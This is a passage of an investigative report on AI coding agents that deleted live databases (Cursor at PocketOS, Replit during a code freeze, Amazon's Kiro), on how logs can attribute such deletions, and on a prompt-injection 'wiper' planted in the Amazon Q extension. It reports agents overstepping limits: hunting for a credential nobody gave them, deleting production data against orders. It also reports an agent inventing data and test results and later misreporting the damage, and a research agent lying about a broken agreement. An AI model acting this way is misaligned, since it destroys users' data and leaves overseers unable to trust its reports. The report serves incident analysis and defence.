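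The same explanation quotes a rule from the agent's general instructions against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and this deletion was a request to Railway, so the rule did not literally cover it, though its purpose plainly did. Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own rules for the project. Even if the rule did not apply at all, the lack of a prohibition would not be an instruction to delete.

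There is less evidence about approval than the public argument suggests. Crane quotes Cursor's advertised protections at length, including guardrails that "can stop" dangerous commands and a mode that restricts the agent to reading until a person approves, but he doesn't describe PocketOS's own settings. If PocketOS had let Cursor run commands without asking, someone could argue that the company had given standing authority for commands in general, though hardly for deleting production data during a staging task. If Cursor did ask and somebody clicked to allow the command, that was an approval. If ICAEW is right that Crane was at the screen, his presence would not count as approval.

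The token's purpose is no better documented. Crane knew that it was for domains, but its scope did not limit it to them. To Railway, the request looked like a customer deleting its own storage. A grant for one named operation would have shown Railway the purpose, and Railway could have refused the call.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. His best argument is that a written instruction to a model is only advice, and that only the systems receiving the model's requests can enforce a limit. PocketOS had paid for what he calls the best model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules, yet the deletion went through. He also cites earlier trouble at Cursor, including a December 2025 case where a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran further commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug.

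Critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, the Australian professional body for computing. His reply makes a fair point about authority, but it is a weak defence of PocketOS's security, because the company ran the agent on a machine where it could read a file containing an unlimited token.

Railway's best argument is that it did what an authenticated customer asked, as it would have done for any release script. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. But Railway's Abdelwahab concedes in a post that the token-creation page did not make the right scope obvious and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware took the post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

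ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib reports no answer from either. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who writes for the database software company Prisma, makes an argument that would help them. He contends that deletions like these are failures of the tools, which have long left users to avoid the traps themselves, and that agents just fall into those traps faster. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma's product, and his argument doesn't explain why an agent went looking for a token outside its task.

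Railway's failure to delay deletions made through its API is the hardest part to excuse. It already gave people who deleted a volume in the dashboard 48 hours to change their minds, and it extended the same protection to the API within days of the incident. PocketOS was responsible for leaving the token in a readable file and for having no recent backup outside Railway. The agent's own failure was to search for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and neither company's mistakes excuse that.

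### What Railway changed

Crane ended his post with five demands. Railway's post answered some of them:

| Crane's demand | Railway's response in April |
|---|---|
| A confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself | No confirmation, but deletions through the API now wait 48 hours and users can undo them |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | A promise to make the existing scopes clearer |
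| Backups outside the volume they protect | A delay before the backups disappear, too |
| Published recovery times | No commitment |
| Limits enforced outside the model's instructions | Encouragement to connect agents through Railway's own tools |

The last row concerns Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other systems. Railway had promoted the server the day before the deletion, and Crane warned that it used the same authorisation model as the token. According to Abdelwahab, however, a user logs in through the browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to open. The agent then gets short-lived access to a fixed set of tools, with no token left on disk. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" there goes too far, because the agent could still do damage with any destructive tool in the set.

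PocketOS's old token should no longer work. After an unrelated breach in October, Railway invalidated the API and project tokens that customers had created before the breach, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026).

### July 2026: a live database in the place of a disposable one

Three months after the PocketOS deletion, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the database of a personal web project. The most detailed report is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The Russian headline quotes the agent's message that the database was destroyed and the agent was to blame.

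The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and had let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a Prisma command called "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma uses a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it wipes and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the out-of-date record of changes did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

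This developer had knowingly given the agent access to production and broad authority to change the database's structure. No sensible reading of that authority covered wiping the data, but a request for approval might not have prevented it. An approver would have seen a command for making a comparison and might have missed that one address made it destructive. Madden confirms that Prisma wipes a shadow database on every run without asking. Prisma 8, the new version, doesn't use one.

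This case is less well documented than PocketOS. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the Reddit post and two articles about the case. It dates the deletion to 28 July, but one of the articles dates it to early August, which is after Antipov had reported it. The account is credible because the command and its result fit the way Prisma works. However, it comes from one pseudonymous developer, and there is no confirmation like the one Railway gave for PocketOS.

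### October 2026: a television season

The evidence that an agent deleted a television season is much weaker. On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

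Tom's Hardware spread the story in English the next day with *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The opening sentence states as fact that an agent deleted the edit, but the article later reports TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor" and not AI. Its suggestion that the agent may have had file-management duties is a guess based on the permissions the agent supposedly had.

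TV4 became more definite about the cause over those days. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that programme director Mia Lindqvist at first called the cause unclear but denied that an agent had acted independently. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Lindqvist blamed the length of the delay on a failed backup. TV4 then announced the result of its investigation, and by 19 October Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, was reporting a human error with no AI involved.

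TV4's finding is on the record and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so human error is the better-supported explanation. However, TV4 has a reason to protect itself and its supplier, and "the human factor" could include a person who gave an agent too much access. None of these reports cites the server's log, which might at least show which account deleted the files.

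## Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an AI agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a platform for writing and running software in a web browser. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had told the agent to change nothing. Afterwards the agent wrote a confession, as the PocketOS agent later did, and much of the press coverage relied on it. The confession was only partly true, which makes the case useful for judging how reliable an agent's own account is as evidence.

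### From the first invented records to the deletion

Lemkin, who is not a programmer, was "vibe coding", meaning he described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the software. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives a timeline of Lemkin's posts on X. He started on 10 July. By 13 July the agent was adding invented people to the database and had overwritten the database without asking. On 16 July it admitted making up test results. The next day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that it had hidden faults all day behind fake data and fake reports.

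On 18 July Lemkin found the database empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He writes in his account for SaaStr that he had given eleven warnings in capital letters to respect a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He accepts some of the blame because he had never imagined that the preview version and the live application used the same database.

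PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the conversation from Lemkin's screenshots. The agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since his last login. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, it said that it had, explaining that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking" and run a destructive command. It added that nobody could undo the deletion, because the command had replaced the tables with empty ones. Lemkin did recover the data (Fortune, 2025).

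Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he also offered a refund and promised a postmortem. His reply is the best confirmation that the agent was responsible, since Replit runs the systems involved. But he wrote it before the postmortem and in answer to Lemkin's post, so it is unclear how far he had checked Replit's logs. Lemkin's later account doesn't cite any findings from the postmortem.

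### Checking the confession

| The agent's statement | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live database | Masad's reply | Supported |
| It had orders to change nothing | Lemkin's account | Supported by the person who gave the orders |
| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin recovered it | False |
| It destroyed months of work | Lemkin had started on 10 July | False of the application, though the records may have been older |
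| It panicked at empty query results | None published | A log could confirm the empty results but not the panic |

The false statement about recovery spread beyond the conversation. Hackaday (2025) reported as fact that Replit had no way to roll back and that Lemkin had lost everything. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, recorded "permanent data loss". The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. If so, the agent was probably guessing, and there is no need to assume that it was trying to deceive Lemkin.

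The agent had begun inventing people five days before the deletion, so its fabricated reports and user data may not have been an attempt to hide it, although SFist (2025) describes them that way. The agent's suggestion that "something" had cleared the database is better evidence of concealment, but it might also have said this because the deletion command was no longer in its context.

According to the agent, its queries returned no results before it ran the destructive command, which leaves the empty results unexplained. Either it queried the wrong place, or something had already removed the data. A log of each command with its time and result would show which, but the published accounts by Lemkin, Masad and the press don't include one.

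### Tool calls, reasoning text and explanations

After an operation like this, investigators may hold up to three records from the agent's side:

- The recorded tool calls, which the harness saves as it runs them, with their parameters and results.
- The reasoning text, meaning the working notes that many models write before they act. A harness may keep all of it, a summary or none.
- An explanation that somebody asked the model for after the operation.

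Tool calls are the strongest of these because ordinary software records them, without relying on the model's description. But the records are only as reliable as the place that stores them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI evaluator METR of a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. This makes an independent record, here the database's own log, more necessary.

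A language model writes a piece of text at a time, choosing each piece to continue everything in its context, which is the text the harness supplies for that call. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the context would have held his question, some of the earlier conversation and perhaps some command results. The model had no record of the computation that had produced the deletion command, and it composed an account that fitted the available text. People who explain a disaster often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing can easily produce the same phrase.

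*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this lack of access as a reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. It adds that models tend to agree with the user, and that a model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next. A responder can therefore put the question to several fresh copies of the session. At least some of the answers are wrong if they conflict, but they may share a mistake even if they agree.

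Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, and the agent's answer repeated all three. Similarly, in a thread on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user asked the agent whether it would consider its confusion a bug. The agent replied "You're absolutely right", and the user took this as a diagnosis. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin also asked for an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks forcing such admissions is a really bad idea. Asking the agent to list its commands in order is more useful, because the list can be checked against a log.

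### Experiments on stated reasoning

An agent's reasoning text can omit what influenced its action, though it looks more promising as evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before acting. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, using six kinds of hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. In an incident, a sentence in a file or email could steer the agent in the same way, and the reasoning could easily leave it out.

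The figure doesn't apply directly to an agent that has worked for a hundred hours. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses earlier research suggesting that how closely reasoning matches behaviour depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The experiment does establish that an influence can be decisive without appearing in the written reasoning.

A model can also state a fact correctly and then act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs in which the model gpt-oss-20b moved around a simple grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way regardless. The researchers also tried to predict its moves from the positions it seemed to prefer. Their predictions were right 29.2% of the time before the model had reasoned and still only 45.2% afterwards. Reasoning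 that mentions a freeze is therefore evidence that the model had the information, but not that it obeyed.

*Social Priors* (2026) includes a case with all three kinds of record. Five agents shared a simulated lake, and the researchers had trained one of them, Luke, to be antisocial. After the first month, the group agreed on a limit of 15 tons each. Luke then requested 25 tons and received 24, which emptied the lake. In its private reasoning, Luke acknowledged that 25 tons broke the agreement. When another agent challenged it, Luke claimed to have aimed for no more than 15, although the prompt for that reply included both the limit and its request for 25 tons.

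Luke's case shows that a model given an accurate record can still give an inaccurate explanation. Because of Luke's training, the case can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents do this. Agents can also either understate or overstate what they did. Luke denied a breach it had committed, while Replit's agent confessed to more damage than it had done.

### Using an explanation as a lead

What the agent wrote is still useful to a responder who has thousands of log lines to search and needs somewhere to start. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies models that settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning, yet it notes that ordinary language is far easier to audit than a model's internal activity. Replit's agent named an operation, a target and a trigger, and a responder can look for each in a record: the database log for the deletion, the connection settings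 for the target, and the earlier query results for the trigger.

Responders can also test whether the stated trigger caused the deletion. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In Lemkin's case, engineers could have copied the project into an isolated environment and replayed the session up to the deletion, with empty query results in half the replays and normal results in the other half. If the agent ran the destructive command equally often either way, the empty results were probably not the cause. The engineers would need many replays because the model's output varies. They would also need the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

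*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that only causal tests can establish whether stated reasoning drove an answer. Its test suppresses concepts inside the model and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Few companies can do that to a vendor's model, so replaying the session is more realistic.

If empty query results were confirmed as the cause of the deletion, Replit would know what to repair, but Lemkin would still not have permitted the deletion.

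### The freeze as an instruction and as a rule

At PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion. Lemkin had gone further and prohibited changes, which in effect withdrew any standing authority the agent had to run commands while it built the application. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The agent's technical permission hadn't changed, so the database still accepted the command.

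Even the wording of the freeze is uncertain. PC Gamer quotes the agent citing a directive of "NO MORE CHANGES without permission", while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* has "without explicit permission". SFist quotes another directive, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". That one might allow a change once the agent has displayed it, without waiting for an answer. Lemkin may have given all of these orders at different times. To use the freeze as authorisation evidence, an investigator would need four things:

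| What to keep | In what form | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every warning word for word, and any later message that relaxed it | Whether the freeze covered database commands as well as code |
| Time | A timestamp that matches the database's clock | Whether the freeze was in force when the command ran |
| Author | The signed-in user who sent it | Whether that person had authority over the live data |
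| Context | The complete input for the model call that produced the deletion | Whether the model had received the freeze |

The last item is the easiest to lose. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness may shorten a long conversation by dropping or summarising old messages. In a later case, an instruction to await approval was lost this way. If the freeze was in the context when the agent deleted the database, the model failed to follow it. If not, the harness failed to deliver it, and a more obedient model would have made no difference. The agent could quote the freeze afterwards, but that shows only what was in the context when it answered.

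Even a saved file of instructions proves only what the user wrote, not what the model received. Replit lets users put instructions in a file called replit.md, which the agent reads into its context. The agent can also edit the file, and Replit warns that the agent may not fully process an extremely large one. In the forum thread *Replit.md fundamental issue*, users report that the agent overlooks instructions in the file, and one of them starts every new chat by telling the agent to read it.

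An enforced rule, such as limiting the agent to a read-only database account, blocks deletions regardless of what is in the agent's context, and the database can log the blocked attempts. Lemkin writes that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

Written records of permission also make violations easier to detect. Hua and colleagues built a system that checks agents' logs against rules such as "no destructive actions without permission". When much of the relevant information existed only in conversation, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. After they changed the agents' harnesses to record authorisations and security-relevant actions as structured data, it detected 79.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

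### Replit's safeguards since the deletion

Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, access to internal documentation for the agent, and a mode for planning without changing anything. Separating the databases was the most important change because it removed the permission the agent had misused. According to Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database*, some older applications that users had copied from others still shared a database between development and live use until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

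Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Structural changes reach the production database only when a user publishes the application and approves them, after a warning about any that could remove data. This protection applies to the production database that Replit manages. If an application uses an outside database, the agent's access presumably depends on the credential it finds.

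The planning mode is also available. Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes a switch that lets users discuss work with the agent without modifying code. Lemkin welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit also keeps more evidence than Lemkin published, but a routine rollback can make it hard to retrieve. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a checkpoint stores the conversation and the agent's memory along with the project, and that a rollback restores all three to their earlier state. An agent questioned after a rollback may therefore have no record of the deletion in its context. Users can return to a later checkpoint, but once they make new changes after the rollback, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the history. Responders should export the conversation before they restore anything.

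Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, for seven days by default. A user can inspect the tables as they were at a chosen moment without altering live data, which would let an investigator see when the records disappeared and match that time to a tool call. Replit warns that history from before a change of database credentials may no longer be viewable. Security teams usually change credentials soon after an incident, so they should copy the relevant history first if they can do so without leaving an attacker connected.

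## Amazon's Kiro: a dispute over whether a person or an agent caused an outage

In mid-December 2025, some Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers lost access to a tool that shows them what they spend. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused the interruption by deleting the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was a person's mistake in setting up access, not AI. Railway and Replit had both accepted that an agent carried out the deletion on their systems. Amazon built the agent, runs the cloud and holds the logs, which it has not published.

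### The two accounts

The Financial Times based its report on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment usually means the servers, settings and software that a service runs on. Neither side has specified which of these Kiro deleted.

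Amazon published its reply the next day. The main points compare as follows:

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A customer-facing system for managing costs | AWS Cost Explorer, and nothing else |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Who or what made the change | Kiro, which engineers had allowed to act | Not stated in the reply |
| Cause | The agent's decision to delete and recreate | A role with wrongly set permissions |
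| Second incident | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon said in its reply that the disruption was in one of AWS's 39 regions, the geographic areas into which it divides its cloud. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* cites the company as saying that it affected parts of mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says Amazon also objects to the word "outage". Amazon corrected other parts of the report in detail but gave no other figure for the 13-hour duration, so that figure is probably right.

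The two sides are closer on permissions than their dispute suggests. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times' sources said the agent was working with an operator's permissions at a time when peer review was not mandatory. *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, a Particle.news summary, reports that Amazon said the permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

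The second incident is much less clear. Reuters took the Financial Times to be reporting two outages in December, while The Decoder says only that the second happened "in recent months". Amazon's denial covers only AWS, so it doesn't rule out an incident elsewhere in the company.

### User error or the agent's choice

A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or a program takes on for a limited time. Amazon says somebody had set this one wrongly. If the permissions had been correct, AWS would have refused the deletion no matter what had requested it. A faulty script or a mistyped command could have done the same damage with the permissions the role had. AWS applies the same reasoning when it advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to design those permissions accordingly. If Kiro also asks for approval before acting, a person either approved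 the deletion or had turned off the request for approval.

The opposing explanation is that Kiro made a choice that an engineer with the same access would not have made. An engineer who knew that customers were using a service would probably have looked for a smaller repair than deleting it. AWS's security guidance also supports this explanation. It says that an administrator with a broad role uses judgement about what to delete and when, while an agent with the same role works at machine speed without that judgement. Amazon, in its reply, compares Kiro with "any developer tool", but an ordinary script deletes what its author told it to delete, whereas Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are right, came up with the deletion itself.

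Engineers sometimes delete and recreate an environment on purpose, when that is quicker than finding the fault, so someone may have asked Kiro to do this.

Both explanations can be true. The wrongly set role explains why the deletion succeeded, and the agent's choice would explain why it was attempted. Amazon can inspect the role, so its account of the permissions deserves some weight. But its conclusion that AI was not the cause goes beyond what it has published, because someone or something still had to use those permissions to delete the service. The Financial Times' account of the agent's decision comes from anonymous sources, but Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro made the change, although it had an obvious opportunity to do so. Kiro therefore most likely carried out the deletion under a role that should not have allowed it, though it remains unclear whether the deletion was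 Kiro's own idea.

### The records that would settle it

Four records would answer most of the remaining questions:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| AWS's audit log of the deletion | Which role and session sent the request, and with what software |
| Kiro's agent log | What the engineers asked for, and whether they or the agent first proposed a deletion |
| Kiro's approval settings and any approval | Whether Kiro asked, and what a person agreed to |
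| The history of the role's permissions | Who set them, when, and what they were supposed to be |

None of them is public. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but never shared it publicly.

The approval record is particularly important because Amazon's point about Kiro's default leaves several possibilities:

- Kiro asked and an engineer accepted. There was then an approval, although the engineer may not have understood that the command would delete a live service.
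- An engineer had let Kiro run commands without asking. As at PocketOS, an investigator would need to know which commands this standing authority covered.
- Kiro acted without asking although the default was on. In that case the harness failed, and "user error" would be an incomplete description.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That account fits the second possibility best, but the employee was talking about at least two outages together and did not describe Kiro's settings.

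### Changes to the review of engineers' work

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December interruption but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This could mean that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to live systems, or must approve each change made there. The Stack asked whether the requirement covers an agent's access at all. If an agent uses access that a colleague approved for an engineer a week earlier, that colleague has reviewed the engineer but not the agent's command.

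A month later, after trouble on Amazon's retail website, there were reports that the company had also introduced a special rule for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, described a meeting about the failures, which the Financial Times had counted as four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon's statements confirm peer review for production access, but the company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

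According to Amazon, only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An audit log naming the engineer would be correct, because a person made the change. The AI's part would appear only in the record of the conversation, if anyone had kept one.

Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC found that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing detail. Either way, an investigator who relies on a postmortem should ask for its earlier versions and the logs it was based on.

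### Why the cloud log names the engineer

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records requests to AWS services, including who sent each one. When an engineer takes on a role, AWS issues temporary credentials, which the engineer's computer keeps for later commands. A coding agent on the same computer can use them too. According to AWS's guidance, this is common, and developers choosing credentials for their agents often pick their own administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. CloudTrail then records that role, whether the engineer typed the command or the agent generated it.

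The usual investigation techniques don't help much in telling an engineer's actions from an agent's. In a worked example of an intrusion, AWS connects separate log entries because they share a role and a source address. An engineer and an agent on one laptop also share both, so the same technique would merge their actions into a single trail.

Amazon hasn't published how Kiro got its access in December. A "misconfigured role" could mean that Kiro worked under an engineer's role, or that it had its own role that was too broad.

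### The fields that can tell them apart

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the reference page for the part of an entry that describes the sender, lists most of the fields an investigator could try. Their value depends on how the company set up access beforehand:

| Field | What it contains | Does it separate an agent from an engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The permissions in use | Only if agents have roles of their own |
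| Session name | A label chosen when someone takes on the role | Yes, if each agent session gets a distinct label |
| Source identity | The original user behind the session | No, it can name the engineer in both cases |
| Second-factor sign-in | Whether the user signed in with a second device | No, an agent can use the session afterwards |
| Client | The software that sent the request | Sometimes, if the software identifies itself |
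| "invokedBy" | An AWS service that made the request | Yes, for agents that go through AWS's own agent servers |

Administrators can make two of these more reliable by having AWS require a source identity and a session name from anyone who takes on a role. The source identity stays with the session even if its holder switches roles, so an agent's role can still be traced to a person. But requiring a session name only helps if the company controls what the name contains. An agent started from an engineer's existing session would keep the engineer's session name.

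Amazon has used the client field to mark requests from its own tools. *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) describes markers that Amazon Q Developer automatically adds to its command-line requests to AWS, one for its command-line tool and another for its use inside a code editor. A company can write rules that let marked requests read data but not change it. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide* records that the Q command-line tool became Kiro's on 17 November 2025, about a month before the interruption. If the markers survived the change and the engineers were using that tool, Amazon's log could show that Kiro sent the request. A marker is still weak evidence, because the sending software writes it and another program could copy it or leave it out.

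Markers that AWS adds are stronger evidence because the sender cannot forge them. Like Railway, AWS runs MCP servers that agents can connect through. When an agent sends a request through one of these servers, the server adds two values to it. One shows that the request came through such a server, and the other identifies which one. An example rule from AWS uses these values to let agents read stored files but not delete them. CloudTrail also records the server's name as the source of the request. AWS first previewed these servers at its 2025 conference, shortly before the December interruption, so Kiro may well not have used them.

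Even with these markers, an investigator can miss an agent in two ways. First, an agent that can run ordinary commands may bypass the server and contact AWS directly with the engineer's credentials. Its requests then carry no marker, so a missing marker is not evidence that a person acted. Second, AWS classifies requests made through its agent servers as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned on logging for them. Otherwise, the log may include the engineer's deletions but not the agent's.

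Companies that run their own MCP servers can attach labels, called session tags, when the server takes on a role. CloudTrail records the tags in the entry for that step, and an investigator uses the session name to connect that entry with later requests. The server's code sets the tags, so unlike AWS's own markers, they are only as trustworthy as the company's server.

### What AWS, Microsoft and Google offered by late 2026

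AWS offered the most direct record for agents that use its managed server. According to AWS, CloudTrail can store each tool call with an exact copy of its parameters, the result and a session identifier. If the user signed in through OAuth, later requests also carry a reference to that sign-in. An investigator can then trace the change to the tool call and to the person who connected the agent. The parameters show what the agent asked AWS to do, which may differ from what the person asked the agent to do.

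Agents on engineers' own laptops are harder, because they can send ordinary commands. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for this case with a newly extended AWS feature that carries details from a company's sign-in service into CloudTrail. It works like this:

1. The agent starts a command. Many agents leave identifying values in the command's settings, such as the number of the current Claude Code session.
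2. A program on the laptop detects these values when the command needs AWS credentials.
3. The company's sign-in service issues a token that states whether the request is for a person or an agent, and for which agent session.
4. AWS accepts the token and records those details with the requests that follow.

Steele trusts the values because agents generally don't try to hide. That is reasonable for routine work, but the values are ordinary settings, so an attacker who took over an agent could remove them, and a person could add them to make a manual deletion look like the agent's. The method is good at sorting honest mistakes but less good at resolving disputes in which somebody has a reason to mislead.

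AWS also added separate identities for the user and the agent to its virtual desktops for agents, where an agent clicks through business software on a screen. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, reports that the service authenticates each separately and records both. It captures the screen just before each action and stores the images with an AI-written summary. An investigator should prefer the images, since another model generated the summary.

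On 1 December 2026 AWS announced a broader system, IAM for agents, meant to give every agent its own verifiable identity and credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* found no documentation of how the system would relate to existing roles. The site also points out that an agent with its own identity can still do too much if its permissions are broad.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents their own identities in Microsoft's cloud directory, where a company can also name a human sponsor responsible for each agent. When one account acts through another, Google's audit logs can list the chain of accounts the request passed through. This distinguishes an agent from an engineer if the company has given the agent its own service account. Google's documentation warns that the client field is not authenticated. The same is true of the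 markers in Amazon's tools.

### One deletion, logged in two ways

Suppose an engineer named Maria asks a coding agent on her laptop to repair the test version of a reporting tool. At 14:06:31 the agent deletes "reports-prod", the group of cloud resources that runs the live version. The two invented entries below show the same request under a shared identity and under a separate one:

| Field | Shared identity | Separate agent identity |
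|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:31 | 14:06:31 |
| Operation | DeleteStack | DeleteStack |
| Target | reports-prod | reports-prod |
| Role | ReportsEngineer | ReportsAgent |
| Session name | maria | agent-7f3a |
| Source identity | maria | maria |
| Client | AWS command line | AWS command line |
| Source address | Maria's laptop | Maria's laptop |

If Maria had typed the command herself, the shared-identity entry would look the same. With the separate identity, a responder can see that the request used the agent's role, that the session began with Maria, and that agent-7f3a is the conversation to look for in the agent log. A token can similarly identify both the person and the agent acting for them.

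The company can also leave the permission to delete live resources out of the separate role without taking it away from Maria.

Neither entry includes Maria's request, any approval, or the rule that allowed the agent to work on the tool. Without the request, a responder can't tell that she had mentioned only the test version. The label also needs checking, because Maria could have taken on the agent's role and typed the session name by hand, unless the company allows only the agent's software to do that.

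A log entry that identified Kiro separately would confirm that the agent sent the request, which Amazon neither admitted nor denied in its reply. An investigator would still need the conversation with Kiro to find out whether an engineer had asked for the deletion.

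## Amazon Q: destructive instructions planted by an outsider

In July 2025, the same month that Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, an outsider got destructive instructions into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding extension for the popular code editor Visual Studio Code. The instructions told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. They did no known damage because the code meant to start the agent contained an error. If the code had worked, the logs would have attributed the deletions to users who had not asked for them, not to the outsider.

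### How the text reached users

Amazon develops the extension in a public repository on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes but need permission to make them. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the company's automated build system held a GitHub token with too broad a scope. The outsider obtained this token and used it to add code to the repository. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Fortune (2025) reports that the version passed Amazon's verification.

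Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, worked out the sequence from public GitHub records in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 to 20:30 | The outsider adds the text and a change that pulls it into the release |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removes the change from the repository |
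| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 without it |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the incident |

Anderson's *Compromised Amazon Q extension told AI to delete everything* dates the two releases to 19 and 21 July. Bargury's dates are more likely to be right because they come from timestamps recorded to the second. On his timeline, version 1.84.0 was the latest release for about 31 hours, though it stayed on users' machines until they updated.

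The number of users exposed is unknown. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, but that figure counts every installation since Amazon first listed the extension, not just those of version 1.84.0.

### How AWS found it, and why nothing was deleted

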